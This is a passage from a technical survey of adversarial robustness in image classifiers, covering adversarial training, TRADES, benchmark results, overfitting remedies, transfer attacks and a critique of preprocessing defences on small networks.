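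Suppose an attacker has changed a clean cat picture by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because the clean picture is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is also within ε/2 of the input, and so at most ε from the clean picture. The detector is robust up to ε, so any image it accepts within that distance gets the label "cat".

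This search is far too slow to use on a real network, but it gives a way to check published claims. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the detector, then a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best known classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later attacks had broken many of the 14 completely.

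The argument does not rule out a good detector that corresponds only to a slow classifier. Tramèr thinks this possibility is unlikely to explain so many claims, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. That detector rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2, so its clean accuracy may be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

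The 84.5% detection rate on CIFAR-10 covers only a fixed list of attacks, so the theorem doesn't contradict it. The theorem shows how strong a claim it would be to expect a similar rate against every attack within a budget.

### Squeezing on small networks

Cameras and other small devices often use networks built from depthwise-separable convolutions. These filter each channel of a layer separately and then mix the results, which takes less computation than ordinary filters that cover all channels together. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) compared two such networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, with ResNet50, which uses ordinary convolutions. They attacked 500 small photographs with FGSM and applied six transformations, including rounding, median filtering, blurring and JPEG compression.

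The paper's main measure was the recovery rate, the share of attacked images that the network classified correctly after the transformation. The best rates were 52% on ResNet50 (4-bit rounding), 26% on MobileNetV2 (a blur followed by JPEG compression) and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. The paper concludes that preprocessing fails on depthwise-separable networks because of their design.

Mukta and colleagues tested only static FGSM, and argued that stronger attacks would make the results worse. That is reasonable to expect of adaptive attacks, but Xu and colleagues' earlier results on squeezing contradict it for static ones. Their ImageNet tests used a MobileNet, which is a depthwise-separable network, although Mukta and colleagues state that nobody had evaluated these defences on one. On that MobileNet, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy from 1% to 5% against FGSM, and from 10% to 84% against a Carlini–Wagner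 L2 attack. A low recovery rate under FGSM therefore doesn't show that the transformation fails against other static attacks on such a network.

The image-quality figures raise a more serious doubt, about the pixel scale. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how far an altered image is from the original. On the 8-bit scale it equals 20 × log₁₀(255/r), where r is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. For EfficientNetB0, PSNR was 4.56 dB at every ε, so r was about 151 out of 255, far beyond any of the budgets. Mukta and colleagues attribute this constant value to the network's internal scaling and exclude the network from their image-quality analysis, but keep its recovery rates.

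The attack program may have received images with values from 0 to 255 and clipped the results to the range from −1 to 1, which would have made the pictures almost black. This would explain why the network failed on nearly all of them at every ε and why no filter restored them. Clean images did not have this problem, since the network still classified 55% to 92% of them correctly after the transformations. Opening one of the adversarial images would show whether they are almost black.

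The comparison between the other two networks has a similar flaw. At a stated ε of 0.1, the PSNR was 20.19 dB for ResNet50 and 26.28 dB for MobileNetV2, so pixel values changed about twice as much for ResNet50. Recovery rates were highest at the smallest ε, 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about an eighth of one 8-bit step, too small to store in an ordinary image file.

Mukta and colleagues propose using the transformations for detection instead, with the same L1 score as feature squeezing. On EfficientNetB0, the transformations lowered clean accuracy by an average of about 24 points, while the average recovery rate was below 0.3%. Mukta and colleagues interpret this gap as a signal that separates clean images from adversarial ones. But the recovery rate counts only outputs that change to the correct label, so a low rate doesn't mean that adversarial outputs stayed the same. If a filter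 changes the answer from "bus" to "lamp" for an attacked picture of a cat, the L1 score may be close to 2 even though the image doesn't count as recovered.

The detector rejects images whose outputs change, so if the outputs for clean images changed while those for adversarial images stayed the same, as the paper also says, it would reject the clean images and accept the adversarial ones. The 5 by 5 median filter changed the label of 44.8% of the clean images. A threshold that kept false alarms to 5% would have to lie above the scores of most of those images, and could end up as useless as the 1.9997 threshold for 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10. The detector also takes longer to run than the paper suggests. Rounding an image takes 0.02 milliseconds, but the detector has to run the network a second time, which takes about 390 milliseconds on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues acknowledge that the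 detector still needs a full test, including one against attackers who know about it. That test would have to record the scores themselves, for clean and adversarial images on the correct pixel scale.

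## Adversarial training: procedure, results and cost

Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead of its input. The network is trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Most later work builds on the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

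### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attack the tester has already run on the undefended network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

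If the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half. So if the true inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify it. But the program can't compute the true maximum and uses the highest loss that PGD finds instead, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to resist every permitted perturbation.

Mądry's team started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images to see how much it might miss. The attacks ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The team conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks. The conjecture has held up well so far. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 steps of PGD left their network with 45.8% accuracy. AutoAttack, published three years later, leaves 44.04% on the version listed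 by RobustBench.

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, which the outer step changes. If the loss is smooth enough, Danskin's theorem allows the program to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take the gradient with respect to the weights as usual. A small step against that gradient then lowers the inner maximum. Training real networks doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the networks have kinks where they set negative sums to zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

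### The training loop

With the settings that Mądry's team used for CIFAR-10, on pixels from 0 to 255, the loop works like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within ε = 8.
3. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights, for 7 steps of size 2.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
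5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
6. Discard the attacked images and repeat with the next batch.

The program discards the attacked images because it made them for weights that training has since changed. A network trained on one fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to classify that set and still fail on new ones. Similarly, a defence can pass a test on saved images but fail against an adaptive attack.

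The threat model sets the norm and ε. For an L2 budget, the program would divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and project onto an L2 ball. The number of steps has to suit ε. Seven steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by 14, almost the full width of the permitted range, 16. A single large step, as in FGSM, is not enough at this budget. Networks that the team trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD, although FGSM was a reasonable substitute at smaller budgets.

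An attacker can use more steps than were used in training, so the test should too. The CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The protection also depends on the perturbation limit, ε, used in training. A digit network trained at ε = 0.3, on pixels from 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply when the attack's ε rose slightly above 0.3.

The network has to be large enough as well. When Mądry's team trained small networks to classify digits under PGD attack, the networks learned to give every image the same label, even though the same architectures were accurate after ordinary training. Small networks can still benefit at small perturbation budgets. Awad and colleagues trained MobileNetV3Small, which has 2.6 million weights, on ImageNet at ε = 2/255. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at that budget was 27.4%, compared with 36.6% for a transformer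 with more than 300 million weights.

### How the training changes the features

Adversarial training keeps the whole image and changes how much the network relies on each feature, whereas a filter removes part of every image before the network classifies it. A simplified classifier for cats and dogs illustrates this.

In this example, each pixel's value is its distance from the midpoint between the two classes, positive when it points to the correct class. One strong pixel averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it alone classifies about 91% of images correctly. Another 400 weak pixels average only 0.01 each, with independent standard deviations of 0.1. Their sum averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so it classifies about 98% of images correctly. Ordinary training would rely heavily on the weak pixels.

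At ε = 8/255, an attacker can move every pixel by 0.031. This lowers the average sum of the weak pixels from 4 to about −8.6, so the sum almost always gives the wrong answer. The strong pixel's average falls only from 0.2 to 0.169, and that pixel still gives the right answer for about 87% of images. Under attack, a weight of w on a weak pixel lowers the average score for the correct class by w × (0.031 − 0.01). Training on attacked images therefore pushes those weights towards zero.

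Ilyas and colleagues call features like the weak pixels useful but non-robust. When the classifier stops using them, its robust accuracy rises from almost zero to 87%, but its clean accuracy drops from 98% to 91%.

Attribution maps by Awad and colleagues suggest a similar change in real networks. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few example pictures are weak evidence, but Crawford and colleagues provide stronger evidence from measurements. They found that an attacker had to make changes about four times as large to alter the shared features of an adversarially trained network. However, Reznik and colleagues showed experimentally that such networks can still draw class boundaries in different places from people.

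Adversarial training adds no rounding step or random choice to the network, so ordinary gradient attacks are usually a valid test of it. A published AutoAttack result is therefore more trustworthy for an adversarially trained network than for a diffusion purifier.

### TRADES and its weight

The best-known variant is TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The paper splits the errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly without an attack but that a permitted perturbation can push across a class boundary. The earlier network, which classified 940 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 310 under attack, has a natural error of 6% and a boundary error of 63%.

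TRADES has one term for each part:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) and p(x′) are the network's class probabilities for the clean image and for an attacked copy within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the term in this form. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ and note that p(x) and p(x′) can be swapped.

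Suppose the network gives a clean cat picture a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and gives the attacked copy 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is −log 0.9, or 0.105. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or 0.311. With β = 1 the total is 0.42, and with β = 6 it is 1.97, nearly all of it from the divergence term. A higher β therefore puts more weight on keeping the two outputs alike, relative to classifying the clean picture correctly.

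The attack in the training loop also differs from Mądry's. It searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean output, without using the label. This difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the program has to add a little random noise before the first step.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031.

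| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2. The best value depends on the network and the data, so the defender should measure this trade-off instead of copying a published β. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

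Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which no method could avoid the trade-off. Inputs are points on a line divided into strips of width ε, which alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. In this example, a change within the attack budget can alter a point's true class, whereas photographs altered by 8/255 usually still show the same object. The example therefore proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't establish how large the trade-off has to be for images.

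### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The table shows results under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, or in a few cases the nearly identical 0.031. The first four rows come from RobustBench at the end of 2020. The 2023 to 2025 rows come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The last row is the most robust network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of RobustBench's networks with standard ones.

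| Network | Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best with extra data, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million generated images, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.71% |
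| Transformer, 50 million generated images, 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Top entry in VanillaBench | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network with many filters per layer. The first number in its name is its depth, and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic version.

The second and third rows use the same design, so the new loss in TRADES accounts for the difference of about 9 points. Much of the later progress came from more training images. At the end of 2020, the best WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with extra data had 65.87%. The extra images also raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

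TRADES suits extra data because its second term doesn't need labels. But suitable photographs are limited, so researchers turned to image generators. In 2021, Gowal and others trained a WideResNet-70-16 on 100 million generated images and reached 66.11%. In 2023, Wang and others used a better diffusion model and reached 70.69% with half as many images. Image quality evidently matters as well as quantity, although the two teams' training settings may also have differed.

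Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of real and generated images, then attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. With only real images, its robust accuracy was 56.9% and its clean accuracy 77.2%. When half the images were generated, these rose to 71.3% and 93.3%. They peaked at about 74% and 94% when nine in ten were generated, and were almost as high with no real images. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the gain would probably be smaller for a WideResNet. In earlier experiments, the best share of generated images for WideResNets was eight in ten.

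The top entry in VanillaBench uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training by replacing activations close to their average with the average. The underlying design is the same as in the 2024 row, so the modification seems to have added about 1.6 points. This replacement resembles rounding and can remove useful gradients, so a tester should confirm the gain with BPDA before relying on it.

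The last two rows are too close to rank, because with 10,000 test images each figure has a margin of error of nearly a point. Wu's transformer has the better clean accuracy, by about 2 points. VanillaBench doesn't include it, because the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024.

### How much further scale can go

The 2024 result with 300 million generated images comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. A defender with a fixed amount of computing can use these formulas to estimate how to divide it between a larger network and more data.

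Earlier teams had divided their computation badly. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best result with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. Their strongest network was also trained on better generated images. These had a Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, of 1.65, compared with 1.82 for the set that Wang and others had used.

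The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. The team considers it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scale alone. To understand the limit, they showed people the AutoAttack images that their best network misclassified, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In some of those images, the attack changed the picture so much that it no longer matched its label, much as in the example with strips.

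If that estimate is right, even a better network could not recover about 10 of the 25 or so percentage points still missing from the best results. Both estimates are uncertain, because the study with people was small and the 90% limit is an extrapolation far beyond any network the team trained. The limit also applies only to small pictures at 8/255. A change of that size can hide more of an object 32 pixels wide than of the same object in a large photograph.

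### ImageNet and the comparison with transformers

Researchers usually test ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget for CIFAR-10. The top entry in VanillaBench, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues give figures for four networks without MeanSparse, all attacked on the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Type | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
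|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ResNet-101 is the weakest, but it is the smallest and had a shorter training schedule with weaker augmentation (random changes to the training images). The fairest comparison is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are about the same size and had similar training. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points, less than the 3-point margin of error for either figure. An owner who already uses a modern convolutional network has little reason to switch to a transformer for robustness alone.

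Transformers have a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, given enough generated data. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2, with 85 million weights, for 2,000 epochs on the 50 million generated images that Wang and others had used. The model reached 71.31%, against 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights. That gain is within the margin of error, but the transformer needs little more than half the computation to classify an image. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, so longer training accounts for much of its final lead.

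The two types also needed different settings. The best β was 3 for ViT-B/2 and 5 for the WideResNet. Wu and colleagues changed the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates. ViT-B/2 had a clean accuracy of only 75.06% with the usual optimiser for WideResNets and 94.35% with the replacement. The choice of optimiser may partly explain why earlier attempts with transformers failed.

### The cost in computing

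Each step of PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With 7 steps, every batch therefore takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower.

The best results also need far more batches. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors, with 1,024 images per batch. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the reported speeds imply about 2.6 hours for ViT-B/2 with 2,000 epochs and 43 hours for ViT-L/2 with 10,000. The longer run would process 500 million images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a ten-step attack on each. Few owners of a small classifier could justify that much computation, though they might be able to start from a published network.

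Some methods of adversarial training need less computation. One is free adversarial training, which Awad and colleagues used for all 36 of their designs. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the image, and the program uses them to update the weights and the perturbation together. It replays each batch four times, so the perturbation grows over four steps while the weights also change four times. Each weight update then takes about as much computation as in ordinary training.

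Reducing the computation doesn't have to lower robustness much by the standards of 2017. *You Only Propagate Once*, a 2019 method that also cuts the number of full passes, reached 44.83% robust accuracy in RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's network, which has the same design. Both are far below current results, and a low-compute run without extra data can't be expected to match 75%.

Adversarial training adds no computation after training is over, whereas a purifier has to run on every image. But the most robust networks are large. A WideResNet-70-16 needs 38.8 billion arithmetic operations to classify one small image, which rules it out for many cameras and phones.

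### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without stating what a standard model of the same design would achieve. Bunzel calculated the gap for 186 networks in RobustBench by subtracting a standard model's accuracy from the robust network's clean accuracy. For example, if the robust network scores 84% and the standard model 96%, the gap is −12 points. The table gives the mean size of the gap for networks of matching design.

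| Data and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

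Nobody has published standard results for the designs of many robust networks, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related design as a proxy. For WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34%. Of the 184 networks he could match, 90 have an exact match and 94 have a proxy. All the ImageNet matches are exact, so proxies don't affect the ImageNet figure, and they make little difference to the CIFAR-10 figure.

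The figure for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, looks wrong. Bunzel lists the top CIFAR-100 network at 75.13% accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That would put the proxy at 95.34%, which is exactly the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The similar WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is a safer estimate, though it covers only ten networks.

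The mean loss of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 is close to the 7.9 points in the first careful measurement, where Mądry's network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. But the mean includes networks from 2018 onwards, and the best recent ones lose less. Wang and others trained a WideResNet-28-10 to 92.44%, only 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for the standard version. This comparison somewhat understates the loss from adversarial training, because only the robust network was trained on millions of generated images.

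An owner who can choose any design gives up more accuracy for robustness. The most accurate standard model in Bunzel's sources reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The average robust network is 12.0 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 points lower on ImageNet, and even the top robust entries are 5.9 and 12.2 points lower.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that all errors are equally harmful and that attacks always fool the standard model. With the CIFAR-10 averages, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.6 points on ordinary images and raises it by 53.4 points on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 12% of images are attacks. For the top network, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% against a typical 96% for standard designs, the threshold is about 3%. Few systems face so many attacks. The usual argument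 for adversarial training is therefore that an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one, as when a filter lets through an image it was built to block.

### Attacks that transfer to other networks

Adversarially trained networks can also help attackers, including against other people's networks. In black-box tests, Awad and colleagues showed that perturbations built on adversarially trained substitutes transfer better than those built on standard ones, especially to adversarially trained targets. The effect held across designs. When substitute and target were both adversarially trained, the target's accuracy under attack averaged 9.0% for convolutional networks and 12.0% for transformers.

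These figures are hard to interpret because the networks were trained at ε = 2/255, but the transfer attacks used 16/255, a budget eight times as large. With full access, 20-step PGD had already reduced the accuracy of all 36 networks to 13% or less at 5/255. At 16/255 the targets had no real protection left, so the experiment doesn't show that transferred attacks defeat adversarial training within the budget it is meant for.

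Older results from Mądry's and Zhang's teams fill that gap. Both teams ran transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, the perturbation budget they had used in training.

| Target network | Accuracy, standard substitute | Accuracy, adversarially trained substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 86.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD-trained network of Zhang and colleagues | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| TRADES | 87.6% | 70.1% |

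Attacks from standard substitutes barely lowered accuracy, while those from adversarially trained substitutes lowered it by a further 17 to 22 points. Even these were much weaker than an attack with full access, which left Mądry's network with 45.8% accuracy. So the pattern Awad and colleagues describe also appears within the training budget, but most of the protection remains there.

Awad and colleagues found a smaller effect against standard targets, where a closely related design can be just as useful to the attacker. For example, perturbations from a standard DenseNet121 transferred well to a standard DenseNet201. But an adversarially trained substitute is the better choice when the attacker doesn't know the target's design and so can't count on finding a related one.

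Anyone can download such substitutes from RobustBench, so a black-box test should include at least one trained at a budget similar to the target's.

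## Revising adversarial training after each round of tests

A defender who finds a weakness in an adversarially trained network can change the training and test the network again. The right change depends on the weakness, and fixing one weakness can create another.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM takes the least compute to train on, but a network trained on it can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images, so its accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too.

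The table shows results from Wong and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
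| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

FGSM started from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε. The network can learn to classify those images correctly and still fail on smaller changes. A random start spreads the changes between −ε and +ε, but a step of 16/255, twice the budget ε, pushes every change back to one of those limits.

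In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM at several budgets on a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 and much lower at 2/255. FGSM accuracy that rises with ε is therefore a quick sign of collapse.

A random start may only delay the collapse. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), PGD accuracy for random-start training fell to zero after about the 70th epoch. Wong and colleagues recommend checking for collapse after every epoch with five steps of PGD on one training batch, but too few steps can miss it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network, so ten steps are safer.

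If the check finds a collapse, the defender can go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to ten-step PGD for a few batches until the network recovers, then returns to FGSM.

Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average. After every batch, the program multiplies the old average by 0.9995 and adds 0.0005 times the current weights. In a run that Pan followed closely, the collapse took about 75 batches, which make up less than 4% of the average. The average therefore stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Pan also moved the weights step by step from the average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters, so the gradient of the loss does little to bring the weights back.

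Pan's program resets the weights when PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy. The method is sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and the network ended at 7.94% accuracy.

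Resetting also fails with plain FGSM training. Pan's method instead uses a loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run without resets, the network lost its robustness on test images while validation accuracy stayed high, so a final test is needed even when validation results are good.

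Remedies that work on CIFAR-10 may fail on other images. Teymourian and colleagues tried two earlier remedies on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using the settings that had worked best in previous papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about 1.9% for both, compared with 35.5% for their own method, SORA. SORA compares the gradients before and after the attack step. If they differ a lot, the loss is strongly curved, and SORA takes shorter steps on the next batch. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, the directions of the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly fell.

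The simplest remedy is to train on PGD. In the table, PGD training took more than five times as long as the best FGSM run and gained 4.6 points.

### Robust overfitting

Training on PGD can also go on too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. When they continued training a published ImageNet network, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

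The tester can tell the two kinds of overfitting apart by running the same PGD attack on training images and on held-out images. Accuracy near zero on both sets suggests catastrophic overfitting, while a widening gap between the two accuracies suggests robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found this gap much smaller at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets.

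Early stopping is the standard remedy. The defender sets some training images aside, attacks them after every epoch and keeps the weights that classify the most of them correctly. With 1,000 such images, Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of that run. Without early stopping, masking out parts of the training images or blending pairs of them gave only about 51%.

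Early stopping also explains part of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES needed an early checkpoint to reach its published result. When they chose the checkpoint for ordinary PGD training in the same way, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly higher than the 56.6% for TRADES. The TRADES loss therefore probably doesn't account for all of the nine-point lead that TRADES has over Mądry's network under AutoAttack.

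Weight averaging may help further. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack was 44.33% without averaging and 50.49% with it, even though the checkpoint was chosen on validation images in both cases. The benchmark did not test whether the gain came from less overfitting.

More data also helps. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that a standard classifier had labelled, and reached 59.8% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. Robust accuracy still varied by several points between late epochs, so they had to choose the checkpoint carefully. A defender who has millions of generated images, as Wu and colleagues did, can train far longer than one who has only the original CIFAR-10 images.

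### Attacks beyond the training budget

A network may pass every test with changes as large as those it trained on, yet fail when the changes are slightly larger. The clearest example is Magika, a convolutional network that Google uses to identify file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. It reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) disguised files by changing bytes that don't affect how the files work. Changing 13 bytes fooled the undefended network 90% of the time.

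They then trained new versions on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes (an L0 budget). Larger training budgets gave more protection, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed almost always succeeded. Clean accuracy was 99% without adversarial training, 97% with a budget of 10 bytes and below 90% with 15.

Nasr and colleagues used a weaker form of adversarial training than the usual one, because they made the altered files against Google's published model rather than the network in training. This may have made the drop steeper. But the earlier tests on clothing pictures showed that image networks can have the same problem.

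The tester should therefore extend the accuracy curve to perturbations well beyond the training budget. If real attackers could make larger changes, the defender can train at a larger ε, as long as the network keeps enough clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can fall steeply as the training budget grows, as it did for Magika between 10 and 15 bytes.

Nasr and colleagues decided that adversarial training reduced accuracy too much for a system of Gmail's size. Google instead deployed a private version that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before classifying them. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The protection depends on secrecy, so an attacker with full access could still succeed.

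### Attacks of a different kind

Training a network to resist attacks bounded in one norm may not protect it against other kinds of attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ attacks of size 8/255. Its accuracy was 51.0% against those attacks and 59.4% against L2 attacks of size 0.5, but only 6.3% against StAdv, which warps the image by slightly shifting the positions of its pixels.

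A defender who knows all the relevant attacks in advance can train the network on them together. In 2019 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two ways of doing this. AVG minimises the average loss over all the attacks, while MAX minimises the highest loss. If three attacks on an image cause losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1, AVG uses 1.0 and MAX uses 2.1. MAX therefore trains the network against whichever attack causes the highest loss on each image.

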